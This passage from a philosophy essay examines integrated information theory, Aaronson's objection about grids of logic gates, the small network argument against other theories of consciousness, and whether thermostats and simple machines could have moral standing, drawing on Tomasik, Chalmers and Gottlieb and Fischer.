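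In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised March 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the theory to a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory. They programmed it to simulate other small systems so that it was functionally equivalent to them. For one such pair, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues report in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that a network of four units had a Φ of 391.25, while the 117-unit computer simulating it had a Φ of less than 6. These values use the units of the theory's current version, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023), so they are not comparable with the photodiode's 1.

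Findlay and colleagues argue that the result does not depend on what the computer simulates. A new program changes the contents of the memory but not how the circuits are connected, and on IIT consciousness depends on those connections. A computer could therefore reproduce everything a person does, perhaps by simulating every neuron in her brain, without having her experience. So IIT is incompatible with computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. It also conflicts with Chalmers's view that anything with the same detailed organisation as a person has the same experiences, provided that a simulation can have that organisation. Cerullo (2015) argues in *The Problem with Phi* that IIT is therefore vulnerable to Chalmers's thought experiments about replacing brain cells.

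In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel notes that IIT implies some present AI systems are already at least slightly conscious, and that engineers could design others with as much consciousness as they liked. The hardware would need the right feedback, whatever program it ran. Functionalists can also take internal structure into account. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a standard that distinguishes a network with feedback from its unfolded copy, but leaves open whether a stored-program computer could meet it.

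### How IIT differs from panpsychism

Tononi and Koch agree with panpsychists that experience belongs to physical systems in their own right and that some very simple things have it, but they deny that everything does. They hold that a heap of sand is not conscious, because its grains do not form an integrated whole, and that a feed-forward circuit is not conscious either.

They also have an answer to the combination problem. Two people in conversation affect each other, but Φ is much higher within each brain than for the pair, so by step 4 there are two subjects and no third one made up of both. On this view, small experiences do not add up to larger ones. If a larger system has a higher Φ than its parts, the whole has an experience and the parts have none. Other complexes can exist beside the main one if they do not overlap with it. Oizumi and colleagues suggest that some of the brain processes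 psychologists call unconscious may be conscious "on the side".

IIT differs from the view that every object is conscious, because under IIT a heap of sand has no Φ. It is less clear how far IIT differs from the view that matter's smallest parts have experience, because tiny systems inside a grain could still have Φ.

### Aaronson's grids

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that, on integrated information theory (IIT), some devices that do nothing remotely intelligent would be far more conscious than people. He says it would be fine if a theory implied only that very simple devices are slightly conscious.

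One of his examples takes a list of *n* numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and calculates the polynomial's value at *n* points. (It keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number *p*, so the values never grow too large.) Engineers use this procedure to correct errors on CDs and DVDs. It integrates information extremely well, because however someone divides the list into two, each part of the output depends as much as possible on the other part of the input. With a small change to avoid an ambiguity in the definition, Aaronson calculated

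Φ = (*n* / 2) log₂ *p*,

which is half of all the information in the system. For a list of about 10^14 numbers, Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for the human brain. The procedure as described runs in one direction only, but feeding each output back in as the next input would supply the missing feedback. Aaronson adds that simple logic gates with only about three wires each could achieve much the same result.

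*Giulio Tononi and Me* discusses and quotes at length a 14-page reply that Tononi sent Aaronson. Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further, saying that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, which compare two signals and turn on if they differ, would be conscious if it were large enough. Φ for such a grid is roughly the square root of the number of gates. Cutting a square of a million gates down the middle severs about a thousand connections, while cutting a single line of gates severs only one, so Φ for a line stays tiny however long it is.

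Tononi argued that a theory of consciousness should answer to established facts about the brain rather than to common sense, which science often overturns. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, over four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum consists of modules that work largely independently of one another. Tononi also asked Aaronson to consider what it is like to look at a blank wall. The experience includes countless places, each to the left or right of others and nearer or further away, even though it seems empty. Tononi thinks a grid has the right causal structure to produce this kind of experience.

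Aaronson replied that some cases determine what a word means. If a new thermometer gave a lower reading for boiling water than for ice, people would throw it away rather than conclude that they had been wrong about heat. He also accused Tononi of a double standard. If we cannot rely on common sense to judge that a grid is unconscious, it is unclear how anyone knows that the cerebellum lacks an experience of its own, separate from the one the person reports. As for the wall, a rope also looks like an ordered series of places, yet according to IIT a line of gates has almost no experience.

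A reader of Aaronson's blog, Adam McKenty, found a weakness in the thermometer example. We can feel heat in many kinds of things, but each of us directly experiences only our own consciousness. If we had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle, we might be sure that a frying pan couldn't be hot because it has no plug. This is a good reason to distrust confident judgements about grids and photodiodes. But it doesn't help IIT much, because the facts meant to support the theory also come from people, and Tononi needs some way to know that they extend to grids.

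It is also unclear what it means for a grid to have more consciousness than a person. Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* points out that it presumably does not mean having ten times as many experiences, or hearing sounds ten times as loud. Similarly, nobody has explained what it means for a photodiode with a Φ of 1 to have that much experience, apart from having that value of Φ.

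### The dispute over whether IIT is scientific

Critics also doubt that anyone could test IIT's claims about such systems. Exact calculations are impractical for more than a dozen or so units because the number of possible sets of units and ways to divide them grows so quickly. Researchers therefore use simpler measures of integration in people, such as stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and recording how the activity spreads. Oizumi and colleagues report that integration breaks down in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as IIT predicts.

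Such results support what some researchers call "weak" IIT, the claim that integration accompanies consciousness in brains. "Strong" IIT is the claim that any system with the right causal structure is conscious, and only this version implies anything about photodiodes. Evidence for the weak version lends the strong one little support, because integration could be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient for it.

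In September 2023, a group of researchers published a letter calling IIT pseudoscience. According to the blog post *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023), they complained of misleading media coverage and the theory's many untestable claims, but the letter disappointed others in the field, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth. The dispute continued in 2025 with another challenge to the testability of strong IIT and a reply from Tononi and colleagues, both cited in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025). It was still going in April 2026, when Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, including Seth, published a paper subtitled "the good, the bad and the misunderstood".

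The unfolding argument starts from the fact that experimenters find out what people experience mainly from what they say and do. If a feed-forward network could say and do the same things as a network with feedback, no experiment that relied on behaviour could show that only one of them was conscious. *When philosophical nuance matters* describes how proponents use this argument to decide which theories are scientifically valid before anyone tests them. IIT's defenders can reply that behaviour is good evidence in healthy adults, and that a theory established there may then apply to systems where behaviour is a poor guide. Most sciences proceed this way, but it works only if the theory explains the human cases better than its rivals do. Cerullo argues that it is easy to invent a trivial theory that explains them as well as IIT does.

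The word "pseudoscience" therefore seems too strong for a theory that has led to experiments on sleep and anaesthesia. A fairer complaint is that none of these experiments could have shown that the photodiode is unconscious.

### The small network argument

IIT is unusual in having a formula, but other theories also have trouble with very small systems. Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner drew attention to this in 2007 in what is now called the small network argument, and Adrien Doerig and colleagues later made it one of their criteria for a theory of consciousness. According to the summary in *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?*, many theories imply that networks of fewer than ten neurons are conscious. Trying to build such networks is the easiest way to see why.

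According to **global workspace theory**, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and compete for access to a shared workspace. Whatever gets in becomes conscious because the workspace broadcasts it to the rest of the system. A crude version needs only six units. One detects light and another detects sound, and each turns on its own workspace unit. The two workspace units suppress each other, so only one can be on at a time. The active one sends its signal to a memory unit, a motor unit and back to the detectors. This network has competition, limited capacity and broadcast.

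A defender will say that the six-unit system has nothing like the workspace in a human brain, which serves language, planning and much else. This reply faces what *The search for invertebrate consciousness* calls the "dilemma of demandingness". A healthy human workspace is probably sufficient for consciousness, but no other animal has one, and global workspace theory does not specify how far the requirement can be weakened. Schwitzgebel mentions a paper in which the workspace theorist Stanislas Dehaene and others argued that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few straightforward changes. A self-driving car is much more complicated than the six-unit system, but still very different from a brain.

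**Recurrent processing theory.** When someone looks at a picture, signals first pass forward through the visual areas of the brain, and later areas then send signals back to earlier ones. Recurrent processing theorists hold that the person becomes conscious of the picture only with this feedback. If feedback alone is sufficient, two units are enough, and the minimal photodiode is conscious. Oizumi and colleagues think that feedback is necessary but not sufficient, and they note that the brain is full of loops that do not seem to contribute to consciousness. A recurrent processing theorist could say the same, but would then have to explain what distinguishes the loops that do contribute.

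**Higher-order theories** tie consciousness to a system's representation of its own states. A person consciously sees red when one of her states represents red and she also represents herself, in some suitable way, as being in that state. A smoke alarm might have one circuit that detects smoke and another that registers whether the first is on. If registering is a way of representing, the alarm meets this condition. Most higher-order theorists want something richer, such as a thought that one is seeing red. Thoughts of this kind seem to need concepts and connections with other thoughts, so on this view a good argument that simple machines lack even proto-beliefs would also be an argument that they lack experiences.

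### Accepting, adding or rejecting

If a tiny network meets a theory's conditions for consciousness, the theorist can accept that it has a tiny amount of consciousness, as defenders of IIT openly do. Albantakis thinks such networks are useful, even though nobody can check whether they are conscious, because they force theorists to say exactly what they mean. For example, someone who tries to build a global workspace out of logic gates soon finds out which parts of the theory are vague. Albantakis also accepts that a theory can only be validated through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. Accepting that a small network is conscious therefore follows from trusting the theory and adds no evidence for it.

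Theorists can instead add a condition, such as a minimum size, a certain complexity or a living body. Doerig and colleagues call such additions arbitrary "curve-fitting", because the theories do not predict them. This criticism is fair if the condition is added only to exclude an embarrassing example, but some conditions have a better reason behind them. A workspace theorist who explains human consciousness by the way many different abilities can use the same information can naturally require many abilities. She would still have to say how many, or accept that there may be no exact answer. Chalmers found it much harder to believe that experience lacks an exact boundary than that baldness does.

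The remaining possibility is to reject the theory. Rejecting it on the basis of small networks alone requires assuming that they are not conscious, much as Searle assumed that thermostats do not have beliefs. *Comparing theories of consciousness* reports that some commentators found Doerig and colleagues' criteria too functionalist and not neutral between theories. The argument still has some force without assuming that small networks are not conscious. If a theory explains consciousness in the same way in a person and in a six-unit network, it has probably left out much of what makes human consciousness worth explaining.

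Chandaria and colleagues make the same assumption in a recent attempt to combine the theories. They group the theories by which level of a system's organisation is supposed to matter for consciousness, from its outward behaviour to its relations with its environment. They then weight each level and calculate an overall probability that a given system is conscious. To check that the method gives sensible results, they apply it to a human being and a thermostat, and they report that it passes both tests. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a method, as Aaronson's example of the thermometer suggests, but it means the result for the thermostat cannot count as independent evidence about thermostats.

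### Consciousness in cells and livers

In *Brains and Where Else?* (2025), Nicolas Rouleau and Michael Levin, a biologist who places simple systems and people on a single scale of competence, reason in the opposite direction from the critics. Theorists of consciousness usually try to explain why it is associated with brains. Rouleau and Levin point out that many of the mechanisms and procedures found in brains are much older than neurons, and suggest that minds may have existed before brains did. If a theory ties consciousness to one of these features, and other cells and tissues share it, the theory gives us a reason to look for consciousness there.

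The blog post *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (2025) reports that others are willing to regard the liver as conscious and acknowledge that this can be seen as a kind of panpsychism. Its author agrees that we should be open to consciousness outside brains but doubts that extending the idea to the liver is productive.

Rouleau and Levin are right that a theorist can't appeal to a general mechanism in the brain and then ignore the same mechanism elsewhere without giving a reason. But they apply the theories outside brains, where the theories are weakest. Researchers developed them by comparing what people report with what happens in their brains, and a description that fits those cases may omit something that all brains have and livers lack. Nobody would have noticed the omission, because every system compared had the missing feature. The argument is weaker still for a thermostat,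 since liver cells at least share much of their chemistry and ancestry with neurons.

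## Whether minimal mental states would matter morally

Suppose a householder sets a thermostat to 20°C, but the furnace is too small, so the room stays at 15°C and the thermostat's contacts stay closed all winter. This is unpleasant for the people in the house, and if the thermostat has a very simple mind, it might be bad for the thermostat too. Philosophers say something has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, and not only because of its effects on others.

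A proto-belief would probably not give the thermostat moral standing. Believing that a room is cold is neither good nor bad for someone who doesn't mind the cold and doesn't want the room to be warmer. To have moral standing, the thermostat would need feelings or goals, or perhaps just experience of some kind.

### What could give a thermostat moral standing

Many people think that a being has moral standing only if some of its experiences feel good or bad, as pleasure and pain do. On this view, a cold winter is bad for a thermostat only if it feels bad to the thermostat. Even if David Chalmers is right that thermostats have experiences, his theory doesn't imply that any of those experiences are unpleasant.

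We can't infer what a thermostat likes or dislikes from its behaviour either. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, make a similar point about electrons, which repel one another. If eels moved away from one another, we might infer that they disliked being close together, because we know something about their bodies and evolution. We have no such reason to infer this about electrons, or to infer that a thermostat turns on the heat because it dislikes the cold.

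Gottlieb and Fischer think that panpsychists will find it hard to deny that electrons have good or bad feelings. When a woman breaks her leg, panpsychists want to explain her pain by the experiences of her particles and how those particles are arranged. It is hard to see how they could do so if the particles felt nothing good or bad. This argument would give moral standing to the particles in a thermostat's coil, whatever the temperature of the room, but not to the thermostat itself.

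A more generous view is that experience of any kind is enough. Chalmers partly supports this in *Sentience and Moral Status*, arguing that only beings capable of consciousness matter for their own sake, but that they need not be capable of pleasure or suffering. His imaginary "Vulcans" feel neither, though they have desires. Gottlieb and Fischer consider someone with even less, Grey, who only ever sees a uniform grey field. Grey's life could contain something good if knowledge is good in itself and having an experience is a way of knowing something. The same might be true of a thermostat with experiences, but it would have this small good at 15 degrees as well as at 20, so cold need not make it worse off.

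The case for a thermostat's moral standing looks strongest if standing depends on having goals that can be frustrated. The philosopher Paul Taylor held that every living thing has a good of its own, which people can promote or damage whether or not that thing feels anything. He left open whether this is also true of self-regulating machines. The blog post *Complexity is a cop-out* asks whether someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is what matters should feel guilty about frustrating a thermostat by leaving the windows open in winter. It argues that "a thermostat is too simple to matter" is not a satisfactory answer, because a needlessly elaborate machine doesn't matter more than a plain one that does the same job. Anyone who excludes the thermostat should therefore name what it lacks and explain why that matters.

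The goal-based view also has the odd consequence that the householder can end the thermostat's frustration by turning its lever down to 15 degrees. The room is as cold as before, but the thermostat has now achieved its goal. If a woman longs to leave a cold house, persuading her to stop minding is not obviously as good as letting her out. It is hard to find a similar difference between lowering the thermostat's setting and heating the room.

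### Tomasik's view of simple minds

Brian Tomasik, who helped start a research institute devoted to reducing suffering, thinks very simple systems may matter a little morally. In *Machine Sentience and Robot Rights* (2017), he says that a thermostat might have "an extremely tiny degree of consciousness" because it detects the temperature and acts to achieve a goal. He thinks consciousness, like intelligence, comes in degrees, and that a system has more of it if it can also plan, learn from rewards or monitor itself, and more still if it does these things in elaborate ways.

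Tomasik develops the idea most fully in *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?* The Goombas in *Super Mario Bros.* walk in one direction until they hit something and then turn round, so describing them as bouncing balls leaves out very little. The Hammer Bros. turn to face Mario and eventually chase him, so it is more natural to say that they want to hit him. In *F.E.A.R.*, characters search for a series of actions that will achieve their most important goal, and try another goal if they find none. A rat has the goals of killing its enemy and patrolling, but it has no way to attack, so it only patrols.

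Tomasik compares human sentience to a boulder and the sentience of video game characters to a grain of sand. He thinks that shooting a character is slightly bad in a way that replaying a film of a shooting probably isn't, because the character would have reacted differently if the player had shot it somewhere else.

In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), Tomasik writes that panpsychism is "always an attribution on our part", and suggests calling a process conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern about it. On this view, we can't first measure a thermostat's consciousness and then decide how much to care, and someone who feels no concern for it has not overlooked anything. Chalmers, by contrast, thinks there is a fact about whether a thermostat has experience, whatever anyone feels about it.

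Luke Muehlhauser, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, questioned Tomasik about this in *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016*. They agreed that consciousness is physical and has no sharp boundary. But Tomasik thinks that every concept applies to everything at least slightly, so everything is slightly conscious. Muehlhauser called this view "pan-everythingism about everything" and objected that it would also make an electron slightly a piece of furniture.

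Tomasik replied that even a very slight fit with a concept matters to anyone who wants to maximise a total. Someone who wanted as many tables as possible would have to decide whether enough electrons, each very slightly a table, could outweigh one real table. But she could decide that electrons count for nothing, because a vague concept like baldness still clearly excludes some cases.

### How he weighs complexity and number

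Tomasik thinks a simple system's suffering can be intense for that system. Similarly, a bee presumably sees colours as vividly as we do, although its brain does less with them. He thinks being shot is extremely bad *for* a game character, which would give up almost anything to avoid it if it could make such choices. But it counts for little in his total because the character is so simple. He admits that this weighting reflects his own "prejudice" in favour of complex and intelligent things.

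This affects how he adds up suffering. As Kowalczyk (2024) notes in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, many ethicists would save one person's life rather than save any number of people from losing a finger. Tomasik allows for this reluctance to add up small harms with a threshold *T*, below which a pain doesn't count. If *w* is a system's moral weight and *S* is how badly it suffers by its own standards, he adds up

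*w* × *S* for every system whose *S* is greater than *T*.

Suppose *S* is 90, *T* is 10 and *w* is one millionth. Each system then adds 0.00009 to the total, and a million of them add 90, as much as one person who suffers equally badly. If the threshold applied to *w* × *S* instead, 0.00009 would fall below it, and the systems would count for nothing however many there were.

It is hard to say what *S* would be for the thermostat in the cold house. The thermostat has only one goal and never achieves it, which might make this the worst life a thermostat could have. But its contacts are closed in the same way as those of any thermostat that has just started to warm a room.

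Tomasik also has no settled way to choose *w*. He suggests comparing a program's length, or the number of steps it takes, with what a brain-like artificial intelligence would need. Muehlhauser objected that a giant table of stored answers might take more steps than a brain, but that he still wouldn't care about it at all. Tomasik himself warns that a program can be long without being important.

He does not think present-day machines matter as much as animals. In 2017 he estimated that there were about a billion billion insects but only billions of computers, and he thought most artificial intelligence systems were less sentient than insects. *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?* considers the roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms in the observable universe. If each had 10^−70 of a person's sentience, their combined sentience would equal that of ten billion people.

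### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose a charity can either prevent serious suffering in 100 people or prevent frustration in a trillion simple control devices. It gives a probability of one in a thousand that the devices have experiences and that frustration feels bad to them. If they do, it counts each device's suffering as a millionth of a person's. The expected total for the devices is

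0.001 × 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000.

Each device counts for only a billionth of a person, but together the devices count as much as 1,000 people, so the charity should help them instead of the 100 people.

The answer depends heavily on the probability. If it is one in a million, the devices together count as much as one person, and the charity should help the people. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between these figures. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel calls the theories and arguments about conscious machines "a morass of uncertainty".

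The total of 1,000 is also an average of two possibilities. The devices are much alike, so if one has experiences, the others presumably do too. There is a 0.1% chance that together they matter as much as a million people, and a 99.9% chance that they don't matter at all.

The calculation also depends on any experience of frustration being bad. If it is just as likely to be good, and to the same degree, the expected total is zero however many devices there are. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that the moral standing of electrons may have no practical consequences, since we have no idea what would help or harm them. Someone who cares about goals rather than feelings avoids this difficulty, because the thermostat's setting determines what counts as success.

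### Ignoring very small probabilities

One way to avoid such totals is to disregard any system whose probability of having experiences is below a threshold, such as one in 10,000. Without a threshold, someone could make almost any remote possibility decisive by imagining enough systems. Gottlieb and Fischer raise a related doubt about spending huge sums on research into electron welfare. The chance of learning anything is vanishingly low, and they think the research would be a duty only if we should maximise expected value even at such low odds, which is controversial.

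But a threshold can give great importance to a difference in probability that is too small for anyone to estimate. The trillion devices would count as much as about 100 people if the probability were one in 9,999, but not at all if it were one in 10,001.

A probability threshold also doesn't answer Tomasik's main argument. He knows how a thermostat works and chooses to give it a very small moral weight, rather than estimating the probability that it has a hidden feeling. Excluding it would require a minimum weight, below which weights count as zero. Open Philanthropy's notes suggest that if he adopted one, he and Muehlhauser might agree in practice. The probability threshold is more relevant to *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), where Tomasik argues that even people who think consciousness is all or nothing should give some probability to the view that programs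 that learn from rewards and punishments have experiences that matter.

### What counts as one system

The total also depends on how many systems there are, and one could count the thermostat, the heating system, the whole heated house or all three. Tomasik illustrates this problem in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (2015) by imagining the people of China passing messages so that together they work like a brain. He would count both the people and the collective mind, but it is unclear whether the same group minus one unimportant participant would count as another mind.

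If every group of parts counted, a device with ten parts would contain 1,023 systems. Giving each the same weight would raise the devices' total from 1,000 people to over a million. Counting only the smallest systems would leave out the collective mind, and counting only the largest would leave out the people. Tomasik chooses the levels and individuals that seem most natural and admits that this is makeshift. The difficulty is a good reason not to use such totals to guide a charity's spending, though it doesn't prove that simple systems have no moral weight.

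### Doubting the premises

Others may take the result as evidence that a premise is wrong, because it implies that a charity should neglect 100 suffering people for the sake of control devices. Perhaps the devices have no moral weight, or perhaps tiny weights don't add up in this way. The absurdity of the conclusion doesn't show which premise to reject.

Tomasik dislikes the thought that suffering in fundamental physics might outweigh everything else. He therefore gives several moral views some influence, like parties in a parliament, so that no single argument decides everything. Gottlieb and Fischer treat the moral standing of electrons as a conflict with common sense that counts against panpsychism but isn't decisive. They weigh it against the theory's advantages, and consider it a fairly small disadvantage if it makes no difference to what we should do. That is reasonable if the theory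 has strong independent support, but less helpful to someone who believes in conscious thermostats only because nobody has ruled them out.

### Real caring

Another proposal is that a system has moral standing only if it really cares about something. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract, calls this having "skin in the game", meaning that something is at stake for the system itself. The talk builds on a late change in Daniel Dennett's views, his 2017 suggestion that a genuine mind has to consist of parts with simpler forms of caring and agency.

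The abstract illustrates this with a company and a volunteer club. A company still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a club's aims depend on what its members want, so they change as members come and go. It is also harder to make the club's aims seem satisfied when they aren't. Altering a spreadsheet could make a company appear profitable, but someone trying to fool the club would have to fool each member about something different. A thermostat is more like the company, since a single candle is enough to give it a false reading.

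The proposal also draws on Terrence Deacon's account of how purposes arise in nature. In his simplest case, two processes slow each other's decline, so both last longer than either would alone. Living things keep themselves going in much more elaborate ways, through constant work by their parts. A thermostat lasts because metal is durable, and it would last just as long unused.

On this view, the winter at 15 degrees is not bad for the thermostat. The householder chose the temperature, and the thermostat loses nothing if the room never reaches it. That would explain why turning down the lever seems a pointless way to help it. The view also identifies a specific property that the thermostat lacks, which *Complexity is a cop-out* asks for, though it doesn't fully explain why the property matters morally. A bacterium has a stake in staying alive, but many people would say that this matters only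 if the bacterium can feel something.

The requirement that the parts care too is less convincing. A club's members already care about things, so the example doesn't show that everything that cares has parts that care. The series of caring parts also has to start somewhere. If it starts with Deacon's two processes, we have as much reason to doubt that they care about anything as we do with a thermostat.

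Having goals set by others doesn't by itself rule out real caring. People bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, and a sheepdog that never gets to herd may still be miserable. According to the abstract, a machine could also care if it were organised in the right way. A thermostat that drew its power from the warmth of the room would have slightly more at stake than an ordinary one, but to meet this standard its parts would also have to keep one another going.
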